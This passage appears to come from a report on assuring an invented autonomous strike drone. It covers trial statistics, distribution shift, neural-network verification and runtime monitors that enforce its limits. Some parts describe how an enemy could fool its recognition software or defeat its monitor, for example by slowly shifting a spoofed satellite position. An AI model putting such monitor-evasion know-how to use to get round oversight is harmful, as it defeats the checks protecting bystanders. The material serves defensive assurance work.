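Suppose the drone makes a mistake on a fraction *p* of its missions. It gets through one mission cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent missions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad drone can have a clean run by luck, so testers choose n large enough to make that unlikely. For 95% confidence, a drone at the limit must have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

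(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the system departs from the order on less than a fraction p of missions if it completes n missions without a departure, where n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). For p = 0.001, that is 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005, or 2,995 missions after rounding up. At half an hour each, they take about 1,500 flying hours, or ten months at ten missions a day. When p is small, the minimum n is close to 3 ÷ p, so 300 missions without a departure support a claim of only about 1 in 100.

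If the drone makes one mistake, the testers need more missions. They now have to make it unlikely that a drone at the limit would make *no more than one* mistake:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Allowing one mistake takes about 4,740 missions, and allowing two takes about 6,290. The testers have to decide before they start how many mistakes to allow. If they plan for 2,995 missions with no mistakes, see one and only then extend the trial to 4,740, they give the drone a second chance to pass. A drone whose error rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that figure.

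The rule also makes it hard for good drones to pass. A drone with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 satisfies claim C but has only a 5% chance of passing the zero-mistake trial. It would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance. A supplier whose drone fails may therefore be right that it meets the limit, but the commander still has no good reason to believe it.

Counting vehicles instead of missions saves no time unless testers put more vehicles on the range. If each mission covers 100 harmless vehicles, claim C allows about one mistake per 100,000 vehicles, so testers need about 300,000 vehicles without a mistake, which takes the same 3,000 missions. Adding a thousand identical hatchbacks in a car park would raise the count quickly but provide little evidence of how the system treats other vehicles, such as harvesters.

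### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that their conditions match those in use, and that nobody changes the drone along the way.

Test flights are not independent if testers fly every mission over one field with the same thirty vehicles. Software that ignores those vehicles on the first day will probably ignore them on the hundredth, so most of the later flights add very little evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that independence is only an approximation for software that makes one decision after another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence between runs by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed.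 A cautious tester would at least report how many different places, days and sets of vehicles the trial covered, as well as how many flights.

If engineers correct the software after a mistake in mission 1,400, the 1,399 clean missions before it tested only the old version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. JSP 936 requires testers to check old behaviours as well as new ones after an update. Systems that change themselves between trials are even harder to test.

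The level of detail in the trial log also matters. Salako and Muhammad study software that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They work out the most sceptical conclusion that an assessor's earlier beliefs could justify after one failure. If the log records only "failure", a finite number of further clean runs restores the assessor's confidence. If it records which kind of failure occurred, an assessor with the same beliefs may find that no number is enough, because those beliefs allow for the possibility that good software almost never fails in that way. Because the vaguer log makes the software look better, the drone's testers should record "missed a launcher" and "would have fired on a tractor" as different events.

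### A smoky square

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's training or testing and the conditions in which it operates. It can make the results of a sound trial a poor guide to how a drone will behave in use, even if the drone itself hasn't changed.

Suppose the drone makes a mistake on 2% of missions in smoke and 0.05% of other missions. Smoke affects only 2% of trials on the test range, but 30% of missions on the battlefield, where shells set crops alight.

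| | Missions in smoke | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 2% | 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.05% | 0.089% |
| Real use | 30% | 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 0.05% | 0.635% |

The average meets the target in trials but is about seven times higher in use. With these figures, the drone fails to meet claim C if smoke affects more than about 2.6% of missions.

The testers could easily miss the drone's problem with smoke. About 60 of their 2,995 missions would be smoky, and the drone has a 30% chance of completing all 60 without a mistake. Even if it did, those 60 missions would only support a claim that it makes mistakes in at most about 1 in 20 smoky missions.

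A better trial would report results in smoke separately and include enough smoky missions to estimate the failure rate in those conditions. Intelligence staff, rather than engineers, would then have to estimate how often the commander's missions will be smoky. If she can already see smoke over her square, her risk is 1 in 50. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires staff to keep monitoring the surroundings while a system is in use, so that they notice if it leaves its operational design domain.

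This method works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. Nobody would have recorded whether a harvester had a spare fuel tank on its roof, for example.

### Recognition software in unfamiliar places

Military image collections are rarely public, so there is little published evidence on how well target recognition works outside test conditions, and some of it is alarming.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to identify vehicles in radar images. One network scored 99% on MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for over 25 years. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle, and trained and tested the network again. It still scored 73%, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could evidently identify many of the vehicles from the ground around them, a problem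 researchers had warned about as early as 2004.

A newer collection shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on new images from the settings it had trained on, but 22.8% in unfamiliar, more cluttered settings. Hiding the background raised the lower score to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of its errors. A model that other researchers had pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

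Accuracy also falls as the angle from which the radar looks down moves further from those used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. A commander who orders the drone to fly lower than it did in trials could cause such a change in angle without knowing that it affects accuracy.

Shaya also tested what happens when a library of reference images has gaps. The network had seen 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and mistook them for one of the 30 almost 90% of the time. When it had seen none of the 40 types from the test angle, its accuracy was 22%, so adding images of most types made it worse at identifying the rest. The drone might therefore identify a tractor missing from the library as a launcher. As a simple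 precaution, Shaya suggests that operators, who know the viewing angle, refer an image to a human analyst whenever the library has nothing close to that angle.

Shaya's networks had to pick one of the 40 names, whereas a drone can hold its fire. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes civilian software that can abstain. On 311 unfamiliar roadside images, its score for minivans fell from 0.91 to 0.72, almost entirely because it abstained on 25% of them, up from 2.4%. Engineers should aim for drones that fail in this way, because they would miss launchers but spare farmers.

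In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made detectors in conditions closer to a battlefield. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, took detectors trained on civilian pictures and ran them on non-public footage from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. Some of the footage showed snow. The best detector reached an average precision of 29%, a score that both missed objects and false alarms lower. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air.

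These scores probably make the problem look worse than it would be for a real weapon. Some were low only because the software left the gun barrel out of the box it drew around a tank. A weapon's developers would also train it on military images, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude is still crucial. But the test was too easy in another way, because it put tanks, lorries and family cars in a single "vehicle" class, so the software never had to tell a launcher from a harvester.

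None of this research yields an error rate per mission, so nobody can multiply its results into claim C. But it is a strong reason to run new trials before applying a figure from one landscape to another. Varied training data may not remove the need for those trials. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that if engineers keep adjusting a weapon to do well at a European test site, it may get worse in places that its training data covered but its field tests did not.

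### Three sets of data

JSP 936 divides data into three sets to prevent this kind of self-deception. Developers train the software on the first and use the second to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team uses the third, the verification data, to check the result. The sets must be separate and independently maintained, because a developer who has tuned the drone against a set of pictures for months can learn little from its score on them.

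The directive is weaker on where the verification data comes from. Teams should collect it separately "where possible", but they may instead split one dataset into three, as long as each part has the same characteristics as the whole. Shaya's 96.8% came from images held back in roughly this way, and the 22.8% came from new places. A drone team could split its data as the directive allows and report a similarly flattering figure. The risk owner should insist on verification data from places the developers have never visited.

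The ministry says developers should show that their data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and that balance may mean including more examples of something than occur in the real world. This is sensible for training, because software learns little about smoke from a few examples, but it distorts a measured error rate. If half the trial missions were smoky, the drone in the example would make mistakes on about 1% of the trial missions, which would match neither its error rate on the range nor its error rate in the war. Testers have to weight the results for each condition by how often the commander is likely to meet it.

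The ministry wants verification data from inside, on and beyond the boundaries of the operational design domain, including edge cases such as a harvester at dusk with its pipe raised. Testers pick edge cases because they are difficult, so the results don't show how often the drone would fail in expected use. Failing ten of 500, for example, does not mean that it would fail on 2% of missions. Testers should record these cases, which help find faults, separately from missions drawn at random from the expected use, which measure the failure rate.

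Developers who lack pictures of an object can make synthetic ones. JSP 936 warns them to check such data from the AI's perspective rather than a person's. A computer-drawn harvester could look perfect to a farmer but lack the patch of engine heat that the software uses to recognise real ones.

### Simulated missions

A computer can run a million simulated missions while bad weather grounds the real drone. It can also create combinations of conditions that a test range may never offer, such as a raised pipe in thick smoke with the sun low behind it. Makers of self-driving cars rely heavily on simulation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that Waymo had by then simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on public roads.

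By the formula, a million clean simulated missions would support a claim of about 1 in 330,000, but only about how the drone behaves in the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the procedure that marks each result right or wrong makes mistakes.

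Testers have to check the simulator against live trials, but they cannot do this by comparing error rates. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one error in 200 live missions is only 18%, so the missions would probably show no errors whether the simulator was right or badly wrong.

Testers can compare simulated and live match scores, which the software gives each vehicle on every mission. Before a live flight, the simulation team would predict the score for every vehicle on the range. The testers would then fly the mission and compare the scores one by one, with separate results for smoke, dusk and different heights. Disagreements close to the firing threshold matter most, because a small error there can make the software treat a tractor as a target. The testers should also recreate each live mistake in the simulator. If the simulated drone doesn't make the same mistake,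 the simulator lacks whatever caused it.

JSP 936 requires teams to analyse, understand and mitigate differences between the test environment and the real one. Some differences will always remain, because programmers can only simulate what they have thought of. Simulation is therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that none are left.

### An enemy who wants the drone to fail

An enemy can raise a drone's error rate by finding out what confuses it and doing more of it, whereas smoke drifts over a field regardless of its effect on the drone. If an enemy soldier discovers that a length of drainpipe on a farm trailer attracts a missile, there could be drainpipes on twenty trailers by the next day, either to use up the missiles or to get a drone to kill farmers on camera. An error rate that had been 1 in 1,000 would then depend on how many drainpipes the enemy could find.

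The formulas work only if p is constant, and here it isn't. More missions on the range will not help, because nobody there is trying to fool the drone. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists deliberately altered inputs and electronic jamming among the things radar recognition must withstand. JSP 936 requires security analyses to cover adversaries who feed a system misleading inputs or tamper with its training data. It also notes that enemies may push a system out of its operational design domain.

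The natural test is to pay a skilled team to play the enemy, then report what the team knew, how long it took and what its best trick cost. A commander would find a percentage far less useful than a result such as "With a captured drone, three days and £40 of plastic pipe, the team could make the system fire on any trailer." If the team fails, that shows only that those people could not fool the system in the time they had. The test needs repeating whenever the enemy might have learned more about the system, for instance after a drone comes down intact on their side.

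Designers also have to decide what the drone does when it suspects a trick. The ministry mentions two options, failing safe and staying operational. For claim C, it is better for the drone to stop attacking. An enemy could then protect the launchers by jamming the drone, but the commander would lose a mission rather than kill a farmer.

Decoys complicate the scoring because an attack on an inflatable launcher breaks claim C if the permitted class includes only real air-defence vehicles, even though the attack may hurt nobody. Testers should report such attacks separately instead of leaving them out.

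### Rates too low to test

Testing can show little about very rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA with systems such as aircraft controls in mind, calculated how long it would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system fails only once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

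Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running for as long again. By that estimate, after flying 1,500 hours without failing, the drone would have a 50% chance of flying another 1,500. Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the common faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

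Claim C is far less demanding. One mistake in 1,000 half-hour missions is one in 500 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability, and a determined ministry could test for it. But a long war might call for a much stricter limit. To support a limit of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 missions without a mistake, which would take 82 years at ten a day.

Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. People sometimes cite the 1993 work as proof that no one can demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably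 not in every case.

When the evidence cannot show that a system meets a requirement, officials can set a less demanding one and defend it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk, an option that Littlewood and Strigini raised. This seems better than requiring a departure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 and accepting a trial that could never have shown it.

### Adding what people already know

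The 2,995-mission rule leaves out all that people knew about the drone before its first flight. Bayesian methods start from an earlier belief and update it as results come in, so strong earlier evidence can shorten a trial. But if assessors choose a convenient starting belief, their final confidence may come from that choice rather than from the trial.

Zhao and colleagues guard against this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor names an engineering goal, stricter than the claim, and says how confident they are that the system meets it. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits those statements and reports the least favourable result. If θ is the earlier confidence, ε the goal and p the claimed limit, then after n clean missions the assessor can be at least this confident in the claim:

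θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, the drone either barely meets the goal or barely breaks the claim, and each clean mission makes it slightly more likely that the drone meets the goal. With a goal of 1 in 10,000, the method gives these numbers for claim C.

| Confidence before the trial that the drone meets the goal | Clean missions for 95% confidence in claim C |
|---|---|
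| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Here the 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's prior beliefs and the test results, whereas the earlier rule only limits the chance that a bad drone passes by luck. The smaller number of missions is enough if the 90% is justified, but an assessor who should have said 10% would stop almost 5,000 missions too soon.

A supplier's track record is one possible source of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If all five of a supplier's earlier drones met the goal, the expected chance that the next one will is 86%. This applies only if the new drone is similar to the old ones and someone has established that all five met the goal.

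Zhao and colleagues draw much of their confidence in self-driving cars before testing from simple safety systems that engineers can check by conventional means, such as one that can stop the car. No such system can tell a harvester from a launcher, so high confidence before the trial is harder to justify for claim C than for claims A and B.

A mistake during the trial also adds many more missions to the requirement under this method. For an assessor who began at 90% and cannot rule out a true rate as low as one in a million, a single mistake raises the requirement from 830 missions to about 7,660. The increase is this large because, in the least favourable case, the assessor's initial confidence depended on the drone being nearly perfect, and such a drone would hardly ever make a mistake.

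Evidence from one place can count towards another, but how much it counts depends on how sure the assessor is that the second place is no more dangerous. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor needs 69 million miles without a fatality in one city to show that a self-driving car is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous, another 19 million miles there are enough. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, more than in the first city, because their strong initial belief was about the car in the first city. A ministry that moved the drone from desert to farmland would face the same difficulty.

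### What a risk owner should ask to see

The risk owner has to judge whether this evidence is sufficient. A single error rate on a slide is not enough. The following requests would expose most of the problems.

| Ask for | A bad sign |
|---|---|
| The trial plan, dated before the first flight | The team extended the trial after a mistake |
| Missions and mistakes for each condition, with the expected mix in use | One overall average |
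| The number of different places, days and vehicles | Thousands of flights over one field |
| A log of every mistake and near miss, by type | A column headed "failures" |
| Results from a place the developers had never used | A random split of one dataset |
| The software's score on pictures with the vehicle removed | Nobody has tried it, or the score is high |
| Simulator predictions made before live flights | Someone adjusted the simulator afterwards to fit |
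| The report of the team that played the enemy | They had a week and no access to the drone |
| The reasons for any confidence assumed before the trial | "Expert judgement", with no track record |
| Proof that the tested software is the software on the drone | A later version number |

The drone can still be accepted for some conditions when testing leaves gaps. If the team has flown 2,995 clean missions in clear air and almost none in smoke, the risk owner can accept it for clear air alone. The commander would have good reason to expect few mistakes, as long as a person or an onboard system detects any smoke before the drone fires.

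## Proving and enforcing the system's limits

Test flights can show that the drone rarely makes a mistake, but no number of them can establish claim A, that it *never* attacks outside the area. For claims A, B and D, engineers can go beyond testing by proving properties of the software before launch and fitting a device that enforces the limits in flight.

### Checking every possible run

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a precise description of a system has a stated property. In one method, model checking, a program checks the property against every possible run of a model (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*).

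A toy model of the drone might record only what it is doing (flying out, searching, preparing to fire or firing), whether it is inside the square, whether any time is left, and whether it has a position fix. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states. An engineer lists the steps that can lead from one state to another. Part of claim D is that the drone never fires without a fix, so any state in which it does is forbidden. The model checker starts at launch and follows every permitted step until it finds no new states. If the checker reaches a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there.

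For example, the model checker might print "fix good, prepare to fire, fix lost, fire". Here the software checked the fix, then took half a second to release the missile, and the signal dropped in between. Test flights would reveal the fault only if someone jammed the drone during that half-second. The model checker finds it because it tries every order of events, however unlikely.

Realistic models get large very quickly. If the model divides the square into 1,600 cells, each 100 metres across, and counts 1,800 seconds, the 32 states become about 23 million. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so twenty more would make it 24 trillion. Engineers therefore have to simplify, and *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) warns that a simplified model may lose some nuances of the real system. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*,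 Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) describe how some of them had tried to verify an inspection rover's route planner. Model checking failed on maps larger than 4 by 4 squares. They switched to a method that proves general statements instead of trying every case, and it covered maps of any size, but only for a simplified planner.

Claims A, B and D suit formal verification because they are comparisons between numbers, provided that D lists only things the drone can measure. Claim A, for example, requires every missile to land 0 to 4,000 metres east and 0 to 4,000 metres north of the square's corner.

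Claim C doesn't suit it, because "air-defence vehicle" has no exact definition in terms of pixels. Engineers would need a formula that uses the brightness of every pixel to tell any launcher from any tractor, from any angle and in any light. With such a formula, the drone wouldn't need trained software. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call for new languages to specify perception, including for components that are right only with some probability on data like their training data. Such a language could make claim C more exact, but testers would still have to measure the error rate.

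Rules written for people can be hard to define exactly. Webster and colleagues used model checking to prove that an autonomous aircraft's control system follows some of the Rules of the Air. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says that formalising all the rules would be impractical because they run to about 15,000 words and some are open to several readings. One rule requires aircraft "in the vicinity of an aerodrome" to turn left unless told otherwise. A pilot knows roughly what "vicinity" means, but model checking needs a specific distance. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this type of analysis necessary but not sufficient for confidence in autonomous aircraft.

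### Proving what the software will choose

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues have worked for over a decade on verifying the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions. They program this part as an agent, which stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A belief is an entry in the computer's memory, such as "inside the square", and can be false.

Dennis and colleagues consider it crucial to prove that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This doesn't require a model of the world, as proving that nothing bad ever happens would. The model checker needs only the agent's program and a list of the information that could reach the agent, and it tries every combination of that information.

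*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a professional. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader signals the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, then approves the request. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. The vehicle then takes over the speed and, once it is within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, the steering.

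The researchers checked the actual program that makes each vehicle's decisions, because they considered this important for certification. Their tool was too slow to check a whole platoon and could not handle timing, so they built a simpler model of the complete platoon, with clocks, and checked the timing with a second tool.

Together, the two checks verify safety requirements for both the model and the real decision-making code. For example, a vehicle may start to change lane only after the leader has confirmed, automatic steering may start only when the vehicle is close enough to the one ahead, and no vehicle may leave without the leader's authorisation except in an emergency.

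The researchers left the systems that control speed, steering and distance to control engineers, who have their own mathematical methods. They did not have the detailed software for the radio or the vehicle controls, so they assumed simple models of these and of the surroundings. They also tested the system in a driving simulator and on outdoor rovers, but these tests are not proof.

If a corrupted message put a false agreement into a vehicle's memory, the vehicle could start the lane change before there was a gap, and the proof about its decisions would still be correct. Similarly, engineers could prove that the drone never fires while its memory contains "outside the square", "out of time" or "fix lost", but the proof would not show that these entries are right. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example property that an agent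 will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A drone with a false satellite signal could satisfy this property many kilometres from its goal.

The proof is still valuable because it rules out bad decisions based on good information. A commander expects roughly the same of a competent lieutenant, who might misread a map but shouldn't shell a farm that he knows is outside his area.

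### Proofs about neural networks

The drone's recognition software would probably be a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose numbers come from training. Nobody can prove claim C for such a network, but engineers can prove narrower claims about it.

Verifiers usually check that small changes to a picture don't change the network's answer. A verifier starts with one picture and a limit on how much each pixel may change. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest values each part could reach for any picture within that limit. If the lowest possible score for "harvester" is above the highest possible score for "launcher", no permitted change can make the network label the harvester a launcher. If the ranges overlap, the verifier divides the problem into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation, unless it runs out of time.

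Verifiers have become good at this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool in that year's annual competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had grown from 16 sets of problems in 2025 to 24, and now included an image network with 138 million parameters that had been in the secondary track the year before. Some of the other networks are far from practical use. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the vision transformers, a modern type of image network, had only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. These small transformers classified about 60%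 of pictures correctly.

These proofs also cover only tiny changes. One network in the 2026 competition classified 84% of small test pictures correctly. When every pixel could change by up to two steps on a scale of 255, a verifier could prove the answer right and stable for only 66% of the pictures. For a similar network and changes of up to eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. Another set of problems covers camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a drone vibrates in flight.

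For the harvester, such a proof would cover only pictures almost identical to one that a person had already labelled. It would not cover a harvester with a spare fuel tank on the roof, because the tank would change some pixels by much more than eight steps. If the network already mistakes the harvester for a launcher, a proof of stability shows only that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical pictures.

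Proofs are more useful for networks whose inputs are physical quantities. The competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers about the aircraft. Engineers can define exactly which advice is wrong for a given range of those numbers. Verifying the original properties once took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished, but the competition allows about two minutes for each. A similar proof could cover a network that steers the drone near its boundary, but not one that recognises launchers.

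The verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning tool, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an unfinished newcomer with a late bug. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108 problems with no such errors. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a checkable proof. A risk owner should want the same, because a separate program could then check the result without anyone having to trust the verifier.

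### A monitor that can take over

Engineers can also enforce limits on software that they can't fully verify. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that watches a system in operation and stops it at a set limit. For the invented drone, it could work like this:

1. Before launch, staff load the square, the end time and the limits on system health into the monitor.
2. Ten times a second, the monitor reads its own clock and position sensors. It also checks the battery and a regular pulse from the main computer.
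3. It calculates the farthest point the drone could reach if it started to turn back now, allowing for position error.
4. If that point is inside the square, time remains and the health signals are normal, the monitor keeps the firing circuit switched on and leaves the main software in control.
5. Otherwise, it switches off the firing circuit and hands the steering to a simple recovery program.

The firing circuit should need a constant signal from the monitor, so that the drone can't stay armed if the monitor fails. The monitor should also be independent of the software it checks. Farrell and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection robot whose safety system has to be physically separate from its control system. Claim B is the easiest to enforce, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a few hundredths of a second in half an hour. But if the monitor took its time from a satellite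 signal, an enemy could extend the drone's mission by faking that signal.

A monitor checks only the flight in progress, which *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes as the trade-off for precise information about what a system is actually doing. Its great advantage is that it can be small enough to verify. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes before they occurred, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitors' code was correct, but even for such a simple component it relied partly on randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time and memory. The invented drone needs a monitor that acts as well as warns, because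 there may be nobody in contact to hear a warning.

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a monitor to decide when to hand over to the recovery program. In a flight simulator, it consistently did better than a rule that engineers had written. A trained monitor would probably be a poor choice for an armed drone, though, because it would contain the kind of software it was there to guard against.

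### The margin inside the boundary

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the edge of the square. Suppose the drone flies straight at the edge at 40 m/s. The monitor and the controls take 2 seconds to respond, the drone's calculated position can be wrong by 15 metres, and it needs 60 metres to turn:

(40 m/s × 2 s) + 15 m + 60 m = 155 m

The internal boundary must therefore lie 155 metres inside the authorised edge. This leaves the drone about 13.6 of its 16 square kilometres.

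The margin depends heavily on the assumed bank angle and wind. To turn within 60 metres at 40 m/s, the drone has to bank at about 70 degrees. If it can bank at only 45 degrees, it needs about 163 metres to turn, and the margin rises to 258 metres. With the steeper bank and a tailwind of 10 m/s, the margin would be about 200 metres, because the wind carries the drone towards the edge while it responds and turns.

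*On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) applies the same reasoning to a research aircraft. The designers set an inner limit at which a safety device cuts the motors, far enough inside the outer fence that the aircraft would not cross it. A narrower zone around the planned path triggers a gentler correction first.

For claim A to hold, the monitor has to keep the drone inside the square and stop it from firing at anything outside the square or within 250 metres of its edge. The 250-metre strip allows for a launcher driving away while the missile is in flight.

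If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the errors accumulate. If the position error grows by 2 m/s, five minutes adds 600 metres. The monitor could then turn the drone back at what seemed to be the right place, and the drone might still go 600 metres past the edge. The guarantee fails unless the mission stops first, as claim D requires. The calculation allows for only 15 metres of position error, which would be used up in 7.5 seconds even if the error was zero when the jamming began.

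Every second, a more flexible monitor would move the internal boundary inwards by 2 metres and widen the strip where the drone can't fire by the same amount. After five minutes, the boundary would be 755 metres inside the edge, and the drone would have about 6 square kilometres left. It would have none after about 15 minutes. This is safe only if the error can't grow faster than 2 m/s.

Jamming is easy to notice, but a false signal may not be. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* that runtime monitors traditionally assume perfect information, an assumption that often fails when sensors are faulty. The drone's monitor could compare the satellite position with the drone's own estimate, but it would have to tolerate some disagreement because the estimate drifts. If it let the two positions move apart at up to 2 m/s, an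 enemy who shifted the false position slightly more slowly could lead the drone almost 600 metres astray in five minutes without triggering an alert. A third source, such as a camera that matches the ground to a stored map, would make this harder.

### What to do after reaching a limit

Once the monitor has taken over, the drone still has to do something. No response is safe everywhere.

| Response | Where it works | Where it is dangerous |
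|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone still knows where it is | It is lost, and could cross a border or fly into an airliner's path |
| Disarm and keep flying | Most cases of lost navigation | Soldiers on the ground depend on it for protection |
| Land at once | Empty fields | There is a road, a village or an enemy unit below |
| Continue the mission | Only the radio link has failed, and the commander planned for that | The situation has changed and she can't recall the drone |

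Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines without GPS. After a failure, the drone retraces its path and lands. This is sensible in a tunnel, because the drone has just flown through that space and it was clear. Over a battlefield, the same path might lead back past air defences that are now on alert. Farrell and colleagues also describe a French Army challenge in which teams of people and robots cross territory without being detected. Possible behaviours include stopping to warn the operator when a robot can't navigate, and backtracking when it loses communication. How to guarantee even these simple behaviours is still an open question.

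Engineers and commanders should treat a lost link and a lost position differently. A drone that has lost only its link can still satisfy claims A and B, but one that has lost its position can't be relied on to satisfy claim A. Separating the decision about firing from the decision about flying also helps. In the invented mission, the monitor can disarm the drone immediately, since the worst result is that some launchers survive, although disarming doesn't stop a missile that has already left. The choice between returning and landing can then depend on what lies below and how far the drone is from home.

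The planners must also decide whether the drone may resume its mission if the position fix comes back. An enemy could jam the real signal and then replace it with a false one, which the drone might mistake for the real one. It would be safer to keep the drone disarmed until a person has checked its position.

### The model and the world

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof concerns a model rather than the world. Claim A is about real farmland, with wind, worn controls and an enemy who may be transmitting false signals. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, and some that seemed to be met in simulation were not met on physical hardware.

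Dennis and colleagues largely accept this. They limit their guarantees to a system's decisions and exclude its effects in the world. They also argue that a more detailed model of the world can make things worse, because it may hide assumptions from both its users and its makers. A modest proof that states its conditions at the top is better. For claim A, the proof would establish that if the position error is at most 15 metres, the response takes at most 2 seconds and the drone can turn within 60 metres, then the drone stays inside the square.

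Engineers can then check the conditions while the system is running. Luckcuck and colleagues write a contract for each component of a robot, setting out what the component assumes and what it guarantees in return. Their software turns the contracts into runtime monitors, and they demonstrate it on a rover that inspects a nuclear site. If one component breaks an assumption that another relies on, a monitor can detect it during the mission.

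*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) extends the idea to neural networks that nobody can verify. The method first checks the rest of the system, assuming the network perceives perfectly, to find faults unrelated to the network. It then calculates the minimum the network must get right for the whole system to be safe, and a monitor checks the network's outputs against that condition. On the drone, such a monitor might detect that an object's label changes from tractor to launcher and back within a second, but it would miss a harvester that the network labels a launcher in every frame.

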